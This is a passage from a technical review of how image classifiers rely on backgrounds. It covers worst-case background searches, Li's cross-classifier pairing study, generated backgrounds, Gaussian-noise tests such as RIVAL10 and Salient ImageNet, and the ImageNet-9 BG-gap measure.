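A search over many backgrounds therefore mostly measures how many objects are misclassified on at least one background, and is a poor measure of how often a background causes an error. Adding backgrounds to the pool can raise this share but never lower it. The ImageNet-9 test set has 450 photographs per class, so the search could use up to 3,600 backgrounds from the eight wrong classes. With the same classifier, a larger pool might well have given more than 87.5%, and a pool of ten would have given less.

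The 52% figure is different because the same background goes behind every object. It is also the best result from a search, so luck could have inflated it, but probably not by much, because with up to 3,600 objects from other classes, the random error in a share of 52% is less than one point. The background does push this network towards "insect", but it might not do the same to another network.

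### Do hard backgrounds carry over to other classifiers?

Li tested this in November 2026 by using one group of classifiers to choose hard combinations of object and background, and another group to measure accuracy on them. The earlier results for trucks on the sea and airplanes in front of buildings come from this study.

Li sorted 40 classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%, into 20 pairs of similar accuracy. A coin flip decided which classifier in each pair went into the selection half and which into the evaluation half. Li chose the backgrounds using only the selection half.

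The objects are cars, buses, dogs, trucks, cats, airplanes, horses and trains from COCO, cut out with segmentation masks. Li scaled them to the same length and centred them in the picture. The backgrounds are sky, trees, concrete walls, grass, snow, sea, buildings and clouds. Each background is a square from a COCO photograph in which one of these covers at least 90% of the area and no annotated object appears, so an object left in the background is unlikely to explain the errors. There are 100 pictures for each kind of object and each kind of background.

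The classifiers only have to choose among the eight kinds of object. For each kind, Li adds up the probabilities of the ImageNet classes that belong to it, such as 118 classes for dogs and one for airplanes, and takes the kind with the largest total as the answer. Random guessing would give 12.5% accuracy.

A pairing assigns a different background to each kind of object, for example airplanes to buildings and trucks to the sea. With eight of each, there are 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible pairings. To rank them, Li first measured how much each background changes accuracy for each kind of object:

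e(f, b) = accuracy for object f on background b − accuracy for object f on plain grey

This is the average over the 20 classifiers in the selection half. The hardest pairing is the one with the lowest sum of e over its eight combinations.

Each background can go to only one type of object, so an object doesn't always get the background that lowers its accuracy most. Cars lose 21.0 points on concrete walls and 12.1 on clouds, while buses lose 16.0 on concrete walls and 6.0 on clouds. Putting cars on walls and buses on clouds would lose 27.0 points in total, while the reverse would lose 28.1, so the hardest pairing puts buses on walls and cars on clouds.

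Li then compared the hardest pairing with 200 random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. All the pairings use the same pictures equally often and differ only in which kind of object goes with which kind of background, so the comparison measures the extra harm from a bad match beyond that of an average replacement. The result is not comparable with the 13.34 points in *ImageNet-E*, which are measured against unmodified photographs.

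On the photographs Li used to choose the pairing, the evaluation half's accuracy fell 7.4 points, from 49.8% on random pairings to 42.4% on the hardest one. This is weak evidence because Li searched 40,320 pairings for the worst one on those same photographs, so some of its apparent difficulty could be chance. The lower bound on the drop would be 5.2 points if the pairing had been fixed beforehand, but it is only 1.3 points after allowing for the search. Li had decided in advance to count a drop only if its lower bound was above 3 points.

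The stronger evidence comes from 1,600 new photographs that were not used to choose the hardest pairing. Accuracy fell 6.6 points, from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest one, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 8.8 points. Li estimated the interval by resampling the photographs 2,000 times, so it accounts for chance in which photographs were drawn, but only for these particular classifiers. Only two of the 200 random pairings came within one point of the hardest pairing's drop.

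These figures are averages over 14 of the 20 evaluation classifiers. Li left out the other six because their scores had changed noticeably when objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds. Including all 20 gives almost the same drop, 6.5 points measured against the average of all combinations. A third set of 1,600 photographs gave a drop of 7.1 points, with a lower bound of 4.8.

The result also doesn't seem to depend on how Li randomly split the classifiers. Li repeated the choice with 200 different splits, and the drop on the new photographs was always between 5.8 and 7.6 points.

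Most of the drop comes from two combinations:

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Points lost against grey, selection half, first photographs | Points lost against random pairings, evaluation half, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 51.3 | 22.9 |
| Truck | Sea | 21.4 | 13.9 |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Cat | Grass | 23.9 | 6.4 |
| Horse | Snow | 10.7 | 2.6 |
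| Dog | Sky | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Train | Tree | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Car | Clouds | 12.1 | −1.8 |

The overall drop is the average of the eight numbers in the last column. Airplanes and trucks contribute 4.6 of the 6.6 points, or about 70%. The negative number for cars means that accuracy on cars was slightly higher with clouds than with randomly paired backgrounds.

Li also repeated the analysis without airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea. The hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy on the new photographs by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. This is some evidence that the other combinations are hard too, but the effect is too uncertain to meet Li's standard. The finding that backgrounds that are hard for one classifier are also hard for others comes mainly from airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea.

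Searching all 40,320 pairings wasn't clearly necessary either. The hardest of the 200 random pairings, chosen using the selection half, lowered the evaluation half's accuracy by 5.3 points on the new photographs. The hardest of all 40,320 lowered it by 1.2 points more, with an interval from −2.0 to 4.3, so the difference could be zero.

Accuracy also depends on which background each object is paired with. On the new photographs, it was 57.7% with the easiest pairing, 14 points higher than with the hardest. A researcher who used the easiest pairing would therefore report a much smaller problem than one who used the hardest, even with the same objects, backgrounds and classifiers.

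None of the 64 combinations, even the "easy" ones, clearly raised accuracy above plain grey, and the largest apparent gain was 1.3 points. Accuracy on airplanes fell 5.5 points with sky behind them and 4.2 with clouds, compared with at least 26.9 with any other background. Accuracy on cats fell 2.0 points with concrete walls and 23.9 with grass. At least in these pictures, familiar scenery seems to do less harm than other backgrounds, but it doesn't seem to help the classifiers much. Accuracy on dogs hardly fell with any background, perhaps because, as in ImageNet-9, confusing two breeds doesn't count as an error.

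Some of the agreement between the two halves could come from shared training data, since all 40 classifiers learned from ImageNet and may have picked up the same associations from the same photographs. The pairing is still just as useful for comparing ImageNet classifiers, but the study doesn't show how a model trained on entirely different pictures would do. The study also uses only composites, and real photographs of trucks by the sea could be easier to classify.

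### Backgrounds made by image generators

Existing photographs offer a limited set of backgrounds, but an image generator can produce new ones to order. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) used FastSAM to outline the object and a diffusion model to repaint everything outside that outline, including the background within the bounding box, from a written description. The diffusion model works on a compressed version of the picture, so some of the object's pixels may change too.

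They tested seven ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs from 500 classes:

| Description given to the generator | Average accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None, original photographs | 97.71% | |
| "A picture of a", followed by the class name | 94.70% | 3.01 |
| Automatic caption of the original photograph | 91.08% | 6.63 |
| A coloured background | 83.37% | 14.34 |
| A textured background | 81.55% | 16.16 |
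| Caption, then adjusted to cause errors | 21.65% | 76.06 |

The first two descriptions describe something close to the original picture, so small drops are unsurprising. When the description includes the class name, the generator might even add a cue for the correct label. The accuracy of seven versions of CLIP rose from 77.43% to 81.59% on these pictures. Malik and colleagues suggest this is because the generator interprets the description with CLIP's own text encoder.

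For colours and textures, Malik and colleagues tried four descriptions of each kind, such as red, green, blue and "colorful", and reported the worst result. The average drop in accuracy over the four would be no larger than the one reported.

For the last row, an optimization process designed each background. It started from the caption and, over 30 rounds, adjusted the numbers that represent the text and the unfinished picture to raise ResNet-50's loss on the correct label. ResNet-50 then scored 2.0%, and the other six classifiers, which the process had not targeted, scored between 14.0% and 32.1%. So backgrounds designed against one network also caused errors in others, far more than Li's pairing did. But the process designed a separate background for each photograph, whereas Li had to use one rule for every truck.

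Their choice of photographs makes these drops hard to compare with others. They started with pictures that seven classifiers mostly got right, then tested the same seven. Nearly any change in an answer would therefore be from right to wrong, so accuracy could hardly rise.

The pictures may also have been easier than average. Malik and colleagues ran the *ImageNet-E* method on their own 1,000 photographs, including a version in which the generator is guided to raise a classifier's loss. ResNet-50 lost 6.9 points on that version, compared with 29.92 in Li and colleagues' original test. The starting photographs probably explain some of the difference, although the two teams may also have used different settings and versions of ResNet-50.

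Generators can also damage the object while changing the background. Malik and colleagues compared their method with LANCE, an earlier editing program that lowered average accuracy by 12.33 points. When they covered the backgrounds of both the original and the edited pictures, accuracy was still much lower on the edited ones. LANCE had altered the objects, so the 12.33-point drop does not measure background reliance.

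Keeping only the pictures that models get wrong can turn an easy set of generated pictures into a very hard one. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, generated pictures of everyday objects in 468 settings, such as a backpack in a wheat field. A large version of CLIP labelled 95.79% of them correctly. The researchers then kept only the pictures that this model and three others all mislabelled, and had people remove the faulty ones. On the remaining 3,764 pictures, a smaller version of CLIP scored 20.64% and ResNet-101 scored 12.38%, although neither had been used to select the pictures.

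This confirms that pictures that are difficult for one model are often difficult for others. It also means that the 12.38% figure applies to known failures, not to generated backgrounds in general. The generator also produced the objects, so some of the failures could come from odd-looking objects.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

Suppose a classifier is tested on four cows, each shown on the same four backgrounds, and it misclassifies each cow once, on a different background each time. It gets 12 of the 16 pictures right, so its average accuracy is 75%. Its accuracy on the worst background is also 75%, because there is only one error on each background. But if a cow counts as correct only when the classifier gets it right on all four backgrounds, the score is 0%.

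For any pool of backgrounds, accuracy on the worst single background shared by all objects can't be higher than the average accuracy across the pool, and accuracy when each object gets its own worst background can't be higher than either. The 13.34-point drop on random ImageNet pictures is an average. The insect background that worked on 52% of objects is a worst case shared by all objects, and Li's hardest pairing is a worst case shared by all objects of a kind. The 87.5% figure and the backgrounds designed against ResNet-50 come from separate searches for each object.

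Xiao and colleagues write in their summary that models can misclassify objects "up to 87.5% of the time with adversarially chosen backgrounds". This is a worst-case figure rather than a typical error rate; on random backgrounds, their ResNet-50 misclassified about one object in four.

An average drop of 13 points over ten scenes predicts the error rate in use only if objects appear in those scenes about equally often. A worst-case figure depends less on how common each background is and more on how many backgrounds the researcher tried, how freely a program could design them, and whether the search was repeated for each object. Without those details, two worst-case figures can't be compared.

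Whether the worst case or the average matters more depends on who controls the background. Someone trying to get a picture past an automatic filter can keep trying backgrounds until one works, so the worst case is the relevant figure. Nobody chooses the backgrounds in a farmer's camera footage to cause errors, so the average over the places where cattle go is more useful. Even then, a small average loss can hide a serious failure, because a classifier that misses every cow in one scene out of a hundred, and none in the others, loses only one percentage point of accuracy on average.

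## What does Gaussian noise outside the object measure?

Replacing the background with Gaussian noise measures how well a classifier does with the object alone. Adding noise to the background measures how much accuracy the classifier loses as the background becomes harder to see. Neither test isolates background reliance, because noise can also disturb a classifier that doesn't use the background.

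Replacing the pasture around the cow with random noise avoids the cues for "seashore" or "sea lion" that a beach photograph might add. If the classifier still outputs "cow", the pixels inside the box were enough. If it doesn't, it may have needed the pasture, or the noise may have disrupted it.

Additive noise leaves the background in the image, such as the pasture around a cow, and the researcher controls how visible it is by setting the noise level σ. Plotting accuracy against σ gives a curve, and a steep curve means that the classifier is sensitive to damage in the background. The curve doesn't show whether the object would be enough by itself, because some of the background remains even at high σ.

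### What a small and a large σ do

This table shows three neighbouring background pixels. Each gets a random number z, and the last three rows show the pixel values after adding σ·z and clipping to the range from 0 to 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Random number z | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| σ = 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
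| σ = 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At σ = 0.08, the three pixels keep their order from dark to bright. At σ = 0.25, the first pixel is twice as bright as the second, although it was darker before the noise was added. At σ = 0.82, all three are at the minimum or maximum pixel value.

Noise does less damage than single pixels suggest, because a network combines many of them. Averaging a patch of 10 by 10 pixels cuts the noise to a tenth, so σ = 0.25 shifts the patch's average brightness by only about 0.025. The noise hides individual blades of grass but preserves the overall green of the field. Even at σ = 0.82, a large dark area of value 0.3 averages about 0.41 after clipping, and a bright area of value 0.8 averages about 0.63. The difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.22, which may still be enough to tell sky from sea.

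These noise levels are severe for both small details and whole objects. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of damaged ImageNet photographs, has five severities of Gaussian noise (0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38), which match the first five values in *ConwayNet*'s list. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust the internal representations of image models, reports that noise over the whole picture visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3. It leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object. Four of Moayeri and colleagues' seven levels are stronger than severity 5.

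### Replacing the background with noise

Sehwag and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on ImageNet images with replaced backgrounds and report "a similar drop in performance" for Gaussian noise, uniform noise (in which every brightness is equally likely), green, yellow and grey, but they give no figures. It is also unclear whether these drops are closer to the drop for white backgrounds or the drop for textures; those two drops differed by 29 points on VOC12.

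Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested "1/f" noise rather than Gaussian noise. They cut ImageNet objects out along their segmentation masks and put them on black, white and 1/f noise backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. The three backgrounds gave nearly the same accuracy for all 35 models they tested, including ResNets, transformers and CLIP.

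White Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, from single pixels to the whole picture. In 1/f noise, finer patterns are weaker, so it looks like soft, cloudy blotches. The researchers made it by giving each spatial frequency a random phase and a strength inversely proportional to the frequency, then converting the frequencies into an image. Ordinary photographs also have weaker detail at finer scales, so the result for 1/f noise may not carry over to white Gaussian noise, which is full of sharp specks. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) similarly describes Gaussian noise as a corruption that "leaves the natural domain", unlike pasting the object onto another photograph.

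Black, white and blotchy noise backgrounds look very different, so it is unlikely that they all reduced accuracy by the same amount because each happened to resemble some wrong class. Most of the drop probably comes from something all three share, which could be the missing scene, the hard edge around the cut-out, or any part of the object that the mask left out.

The 12 to 16 points are close to what Li and colleagues measured with random photographs as backgrounds, even though noise contains no rival object. The two tests used different photographs and networks, so this doesn't mean that rival scenes are harmless. In their main experiment, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects into 260 scenes from which they had removed the original object. They used the final layers of ten classifiers to measure how different the pasted object's class was from the removed object's class, and ranked the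 pairings by that difference. On average, accuracy was 14.5 points lower for the most different pairings than for the most similar ones. Noise backgrounds don't vary in this way, so the result is easier to reproduce but less informative about real scenes.

In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Ali Borji used white-noise backgrounds to study adversarial attacks. He trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing, with or without white noise around the objects, then attacked the networks with tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. The networks withstood the attacks much better when he removed the changes outside the object, which is evidence that an attacker can exploit background pixels. The experiment reveals little about reliance on scenery, because the original pictures contain none and the networks tested on noise had also trained on it.

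### RIVAL10

An accuracy drop from background noise is hard to interpret without knowing how much the same noise on the object would lower accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues therefore added noise to the object and the background separately and compared the drops.

Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Each class merges two ImageNet classes. For example, "truck" combines moving vans and semi-trailer trucks, and "equine" combines sorrel horses and zebras. For each object, paid workers marked and outlined whichever of 18 attributes it had, such as wheels, wings or floppy ears. The dataset also has a segmentation mask for each whole object, and the noise test uses these masks.

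The researchers checked the workers' outlines against some of their own and found an average intersection over union of 74.5%. Whole objects may be easier to outline than ears or tails, but some of the background noise probably still falls on the object, and some of the object noise on the background. This would make the two kinds of noise seem more alike than they are.

The main comparison covers 17 networks:

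- four standard ResNets, which are convolutional networks, meaning that they scan the picture with small filters;
- two ResNets with adversarial training, which means that they learned from pictures with small pixel changes designed to cause errors;
- one ResNet trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no labels and instead teaches a network to represent two altered copies of the same photograph alike;
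- four versions of CLIP, which learns contrastively from pictures and their captions, two of them ResNets and two transformers;
- six other transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Three are ViTs, which learned from a larger version of ImageNet, and three are DeiTs, which learned from the standard version with heavily altered copies of its photographs.

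The researchers trained only a new final layer for the ten classes and left the rest of each network unchanged. All the networks then scored between 91.8% and 99.7% on unmodified test photographs, so they started from similar accuracies. Some of the test photographs are also in ImageNet's training set, so the networks may have already learned from them.

The researchers ran the whole series of noise levels twice, once with the noise on the background and once with it on the object.

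### Relative foreground sensitivity

To compare the two kinds of damage, Moayeri and colleagues define relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average.

Suppose a classifier scores 80% with background noise and 60% with foreground noise. The average is 70%, so the formula gives:

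RFS = (0.80 − 0.60) / (2 · min(0.70, 0.30)) = 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 0.33

The denominator is the largest gap possible with the same average. If the average is 70%, the gap is widest when one accuracy is 100% and the other is 40%, which is 60 points. If the average is 30%, the widest gap is also 60 points, between 60% and 0%. The classifier in the example has a gap of 20 points, a third of the largest possible gap.

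A score of 1 means the gap is as wide as possible, with noise on the object doing more harm. A score of 0 means both kinds of noise do equal harm, and a negative score means background noise does more.

Without the denominator, a classifier that loses little accuracy under noise would always seem about equally sensitive to noise in the object and in the background. If it scores 95% with background noise and 91% with foreground noise, the gap is 4 points, but the largest possible gap is 14. Its RFS is therefore 0.29, almost the same as in the first example.

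The drawback is that RFS is unstable when accuracy is near 100%. If background noise lowered this classifier's accuracy to 94% instead of 95%, its RFS would fall from 0.29 to 0.20. The same one-point change in the first example, from 80% to 79%, would lower RFS only from 0.33 to 0.31.

Noise with the same σ also adds up to a larger total change in a larger region, and the background is often larger than the object. To check whether this affected the results, Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with the same total noise in both regions, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. If an object fills a quarter of a 224×224 image, a total of 100 means a σ of about 0.52 on the object and 0.30 on the background. The trends were almost the same as with equal σ.

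### Adversarial training, contrastive training and transformers

The adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, much lower than the standard ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because earlier work had linked background reliance to vulnerability to attacks, so adversarial training might have been expected to reduce that reliance. SimCLR had the next lowest score, and contrastive training generally went with a lower RFS in both ResNets and transformers.

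Transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets when the noise level σ was low, but their RFS rose with σ while that of ResNets stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that transformers shift their attention away from a region as it becomes more corrupted. A ceiling effect may also contribute, because a very accurate network makes few errors under light noise, so its score can depend on a handful of images.

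DeiTs scored much lower than ViTs. Moayeri and colleagues suspect the altered training images are the cause, but the two groups were also trained on different amounts of data, so the comparison can't separate these causes. ViTs with patches 32 pixels wide also scored lower than those with patches 16 pixels wide.

The effect also depended heavily on the object's class. For many photographs of ships and birds, noise on the background did more harm than noise on the object. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks highlighted water and coastlines for ships, and twigs and branches for birds.

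The researchers also painted the backgrounds plain grey. The adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, while the transformers did well. This supports the findings for the two low-scoring groups, because grey contains no noise, so a weakness against noise can't explain the loss. (Grey can still push a classifier towards some wrong label, an error known as missingness bias.)

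With only ten classes, a network rarely has to distinguish between similar objects. Moayeri and colleagues say that a harder task might make networks focus more on the object or use any available cue, including the background, but their study can't show which would happen.

### "Core" and "spurious" regions

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, ran a noise test on 232 ImageNet classes, adding noise to regions smaller than the whole object or background. They call a visual feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it. For a drake (a male duck), the head is core and the water is spurious.

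To find these features, they used neurons in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because such neurons often respond to something a person can recognise. For each class, they took the five neurons that contributed most to the network's prediction of that class. Five paid workers then looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most strongly, with the relevant area highlighted, and decided whether the neuron responded to the main object or to something else. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious by majority vote, and 93 of the classes had at least one spurious neuron.

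For each neuron, the test uses the 65 training photographs of the class that activate it most. It multiplies the noise by the highlighted area, a mask with values between 0 and 1, so the noise fades out towards the edge of the area. Singla and Feizi chose noise over blacking out the area because networks hadn't trained on pictures with black regions, so the black itself could have caused errors.

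Their most striking figures come from one class, drake, and one network, a standard ResNet-50. The network labelled 95.4% of the unmodified drake photographs correctly. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 to any one of the spurious regions lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to any one of the core regions lowered accuracy by at most 4.6. These figures are not averages over ImageNet or over the 232 classes.

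A general weakness against noise doesn't explain the drake result, since noise on the duck's head had little effect. But the test used the photographs in which the spurious features were strongest, so the water in them is probably more prominent than in a typical picture of a drake. Noisy water may also resemble something in another class, in which case the noise added a misleading cue as well as weakening a helpful one.

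Drake is one of 34 classes, out of the 93 with a spurious feature, in which noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This condition is fairly easy to meet because it compares the spurious feature where noise does the most harm with the core feature where it does the least. A class with one important core feature and one unimportant one could qualify even if the network relied mainly on the object.

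Singla and Feizi also compared the average drops for four networks. The drops were similar for core and spurious regions, so they concluded that the networks don't distinguish between the two. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi later pointed out several faults in that comparison in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022). The core and spurious drops came from different photographs and different sets of classes, and the spurious masks were less reliable. The two kinds of mask could also overlap, so noise meant for the background could fall on the object.

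The new test set has 226,946 photographs from all 1,000 classes, each with one mask covering all its core features. Everything outside the mask counts as background. The masks are expanded by 30 pixels in every direction because the original masks often missed part of the object. This also keeps noise off some of the nearby background, so the test may miss some reliance on whatever directly surrounds the object.

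With these changes, all 42 networks tested did better with noise outside the core region than with noise on it. A standard ResNet-50 lost 7.75 points with noise outside the region and 34.64 with noise on it. The earlier finding that networks treat the two kinds of region alike therefore probably came from the design of the test. Four of the networks scored slightly higher with background noise than without it.

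### When noise does damage anywhere

Noise in the background can lower a network's accuracy even if the network doesn't use the background to classify. A standard ResNet, for example, computes features at many positions in the picture and averages them before it chooses a label. If noise covers 58% of the picture, as in the worked example of a box and crop, more than half of the positions add noise features to that average, and the object's features carry less weight.

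In Singla and Feizi's experiments, the network labelled all the unmodified photographs of triumphal arches and ostriches correctly. With very strong noise on the spurious regions, at σ = 2.0, it still got about 40% of the arches right but almost none of the ostriches. The network may rely more on the scenery around ostriches, or an ostrich's thin neck and legs may be easier to lose among noise than a stone arch. The soft masks make the result harder to interpret because they can also add noise to the object. At this noise level, an object pixel with a mask value of only 0.1 would receive noise with a σ of 0.2.

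Comparing background noise with foreground noise helps here. Singla and colleagues use the same formula as RFS, with the core region as the foreground, and call the result relative core sensitivity. These are five of their 42 networks:

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Points lost, noise outside the core | Points lost, noise on the core | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16, a very small transformer | 61.06% | 24.25 | 49.33 | 0.52 |
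| ResNet-50 | 92.22% | 7.75 | 34.64 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 81.98% | 5.08 | 25.72 | 0.31 |
| ConViT-B/16, a transformer | 94.83% | 1.00 | 3.76 | 0.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.62% | 7.31 | 17.70 | 0.14 |

ViT-T/16 lost more accuracy from background noise than any of the other 41 networks, but it lost twice as much when the noise was on the object. Its relative score, which compares the two drops, is the fourth highest. The network is most likely bad at handling noise anywhere in the image. The comparison corrects for that, while the background drop alone would make ViT-T/16 look like the most background-reliant network.

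A low score can mean that the background matters a lot, or that the network recognises the object well even through noise. ConViT-B/16 lost only one point from background noise and ResNet-50 lost almost eight, yet ConViT has the much lower score because noise on the object hardly hurt it either. Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, with average scores of 0.23 and 0.41. This is true relative to their sensitivity to the object, but it doesn't mean that background noise reduces their accuracy more, and for many transformers the reduction is very small.

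Background noise lowered accuracy by about the same amount for CLIP ViT-B/16 (7.31 points) and ResNet-50 (7.75 points), but their scores are 0.14 and 0.46. Part of the difference in scores comes from the effect of noise on the object, and part comes from CLIP's lower starting accuracy, which the formula doesn't account for. If CLIP had started at ResNet-50's 92.22% and lost the same number of points, its score would be about 0.26.

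This also affects how to interpret the result for adversarial training. It lowered the average score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, in line with RIVAL10. But this average combines networks trained against weak and strong attacks, and only those trained against strong attacks scored clearly lower than standard networks. In RIVAL10, attack strength made little difference. The ResNet-50 trained against strong attacks also lost fewer points from background noise than the standard ResNet-50, whereas the ResNet-18 trained against strong attacks lost more than its standard version (8.00 points compared with 6.73). RIVAL10's results with grey backgrounds are better evidence that adversarial training increases background reliance, because they don't depend on how a network handles noise.

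Results for contrastive training are also mixed. Singla and colleagues found that training without labels, which includes SimCLR and related methods, lowered the relative score by 0.15 for ResNets but raised it by 0.10 for transformers.

The same confusion can arise with a single photograph. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) separates two cases by replacing a background from the object's own class with one from a random class. In the first case, the paper counts the classifier as relying on the background because it was right before the swap, and the swap changes the predicted class or lowers the probability of the correct one by at least 0.20. In the second, the swap has an effect of less than 0.02, but the classifier can still be sensitive to other corruptions of the background. An additive-noise test alone would count both cases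 as background sensitivity, although in the second the choice of scene hardly affects the classifier.

A control on plain backgrounds could separate the effect of hiding the scene from the effect of the noise itself over a whole test set. Suppose background noise lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 78% on ordinary photographs. With the same objects on plain grey, accuracy is 82%, and adding the same noise to the grey lowers it to 74%. The grey pictures have no scene to hide, so those 8 points must come from the noise itself. If the noise does equal harm in the ordinary photographs, only about 4 of the 12 points lost there come from hiding the scene. But 8 points may overestimate the noise's own effect in those photographs, because noise stands out more against flat grey than against leaves or gravel.

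## How much of the drop comes from the pasting and not from the lost background?

Pasting a cow onto a beach removes the pasture, but it also makes the image unnatural. A hard edge surrounds the cow, the light on its back may not match the light on the sand, and the beach photograph may contain another object. Flat colour or noise around the cow looks even stranger. Any of these can cause errors even in a classifier that doesn't use the pasture to recognise cows.

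One remedy is to compare two kinds of pasted picture instead of comparing a pasted picture with an ordinary one. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this reduces the measured drop from 19.9 points to 6.0. The other 13.9 points come partly from the pasting and partly from the background, in unknown proportions.

### Backgrounds from the same class and from random classes

Xiao and colleagues designed ImageNet-9 for this comparison. They merged 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They used broad classes because too few photographs in each ordinary ImageNet class have a bounding box. Each of the nine classes has 5,045 training photographs. Five versions of the dataset contain the object, and three hide it and keep the background.

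| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unmodified | Unmodified |
| Only-FG | Cut out along its outline | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out along its outline | From a random photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out along its outline | From a photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out along its outline | From a photograph of the next class on the list |

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both have rough edges, small traces of the old background, and tiled scenery behind the object. Only the class of the scenery differs, so the difference in accuracy between them should mostly reflect the scenery:

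BG-gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Its total drop therefore splits like this:

96.2 − 76.3 = (96.2 − 82.3) + (82.3 − 76.3)

19.9 = 13.9 + 6.0

Most of the drop occurs even when the new background comes from the object's class. With 4,050 test photographs, chance could move the BG-gap by a point or two either way, which is too little to change this conclusion.

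Other networks split the drop differently:

| Network | Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Same | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 8.7 |
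| ResNet-50 | The nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | The nine classes | 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 6.6 | 12.6 |

The two ResNet-50s lose almost the same total on the same pictures, 19.9 and 20.7 points, but one has a BG-gap more than twice as large as the other. The total alone therefore doesn't show how differently they rely on the background.

### What else is in the 13.9 points

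The 13.9-point drop can't all be attributed to pasting, because Mixed-Same also removes the object's own scene. The bird class covers 52 ImageNet classes, so an ostrich can end up on a duck pond, which suits birds in general but not ostriches. If the network recognised the ostrich partly from dry grassland, losing that cue adds to the drop. The object's shadow and its size relative to the scene are lost too. If GrabCut cut off part of the object, that also lowers accuracy, separately from any effect of the scenery or the pasted edge.

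If these effects are additive, the ResNet-50's loss from the background is between 6.0 and 19.9 points. But they may not be. A dog with a ragged outline and a missing ear is harder to recognise, so the background may have more influence than it would in an ordinary photograph, which would inflate the BG-gap. Tiling reduces the gap, since a repeated strip of a lake is a weaker cue than a whole lake.

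The BG-gap also combines the effects of losing helpful scenery and adding misleading scenery. The ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 84.1% with black backgrounds, 5.8 points below its Mixed-Same score and 8.5 above its Mixed-Rand score. If black were a neutral filler, scenery that suggests a wrong class would account for 8.5 of the gap's 14.3 points. Some random backgrounds happen to match the object's class, which shrinks the gap. Excluding them would raise the other ResNet-50's gap from 6.0 to about 6.8 points if all nine classes are equally likely.

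Networks trained on composites provide some evidence that unfamiliar pasting matters a lot. Xiao and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on Mixed-Same images and another on the same number of ordinary images. Their BG-gaps were similar, at 23.0 and 20.2 points. But from Original to Mixed-Same, the network trained on composites lost only 0.6 points, while the other lost 12.2.

The difference only approximates the effect of pasting. Ordinary photographs differed from the images that the network trained on composites had seen in training, which probably lowered its score on Original and made its drop look smaller.

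### Missingness bias

Black filler, like grey, can cause missingness bias, where the filler itself biases the classifier toward certain labels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studies this error in detail.

They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, then blacked out more and more squares and recorded ResNet-50's label as they went. They tried three orders: random, starting with the squares that seemed to influence the network most, and starting with those that seemed to influence it least.

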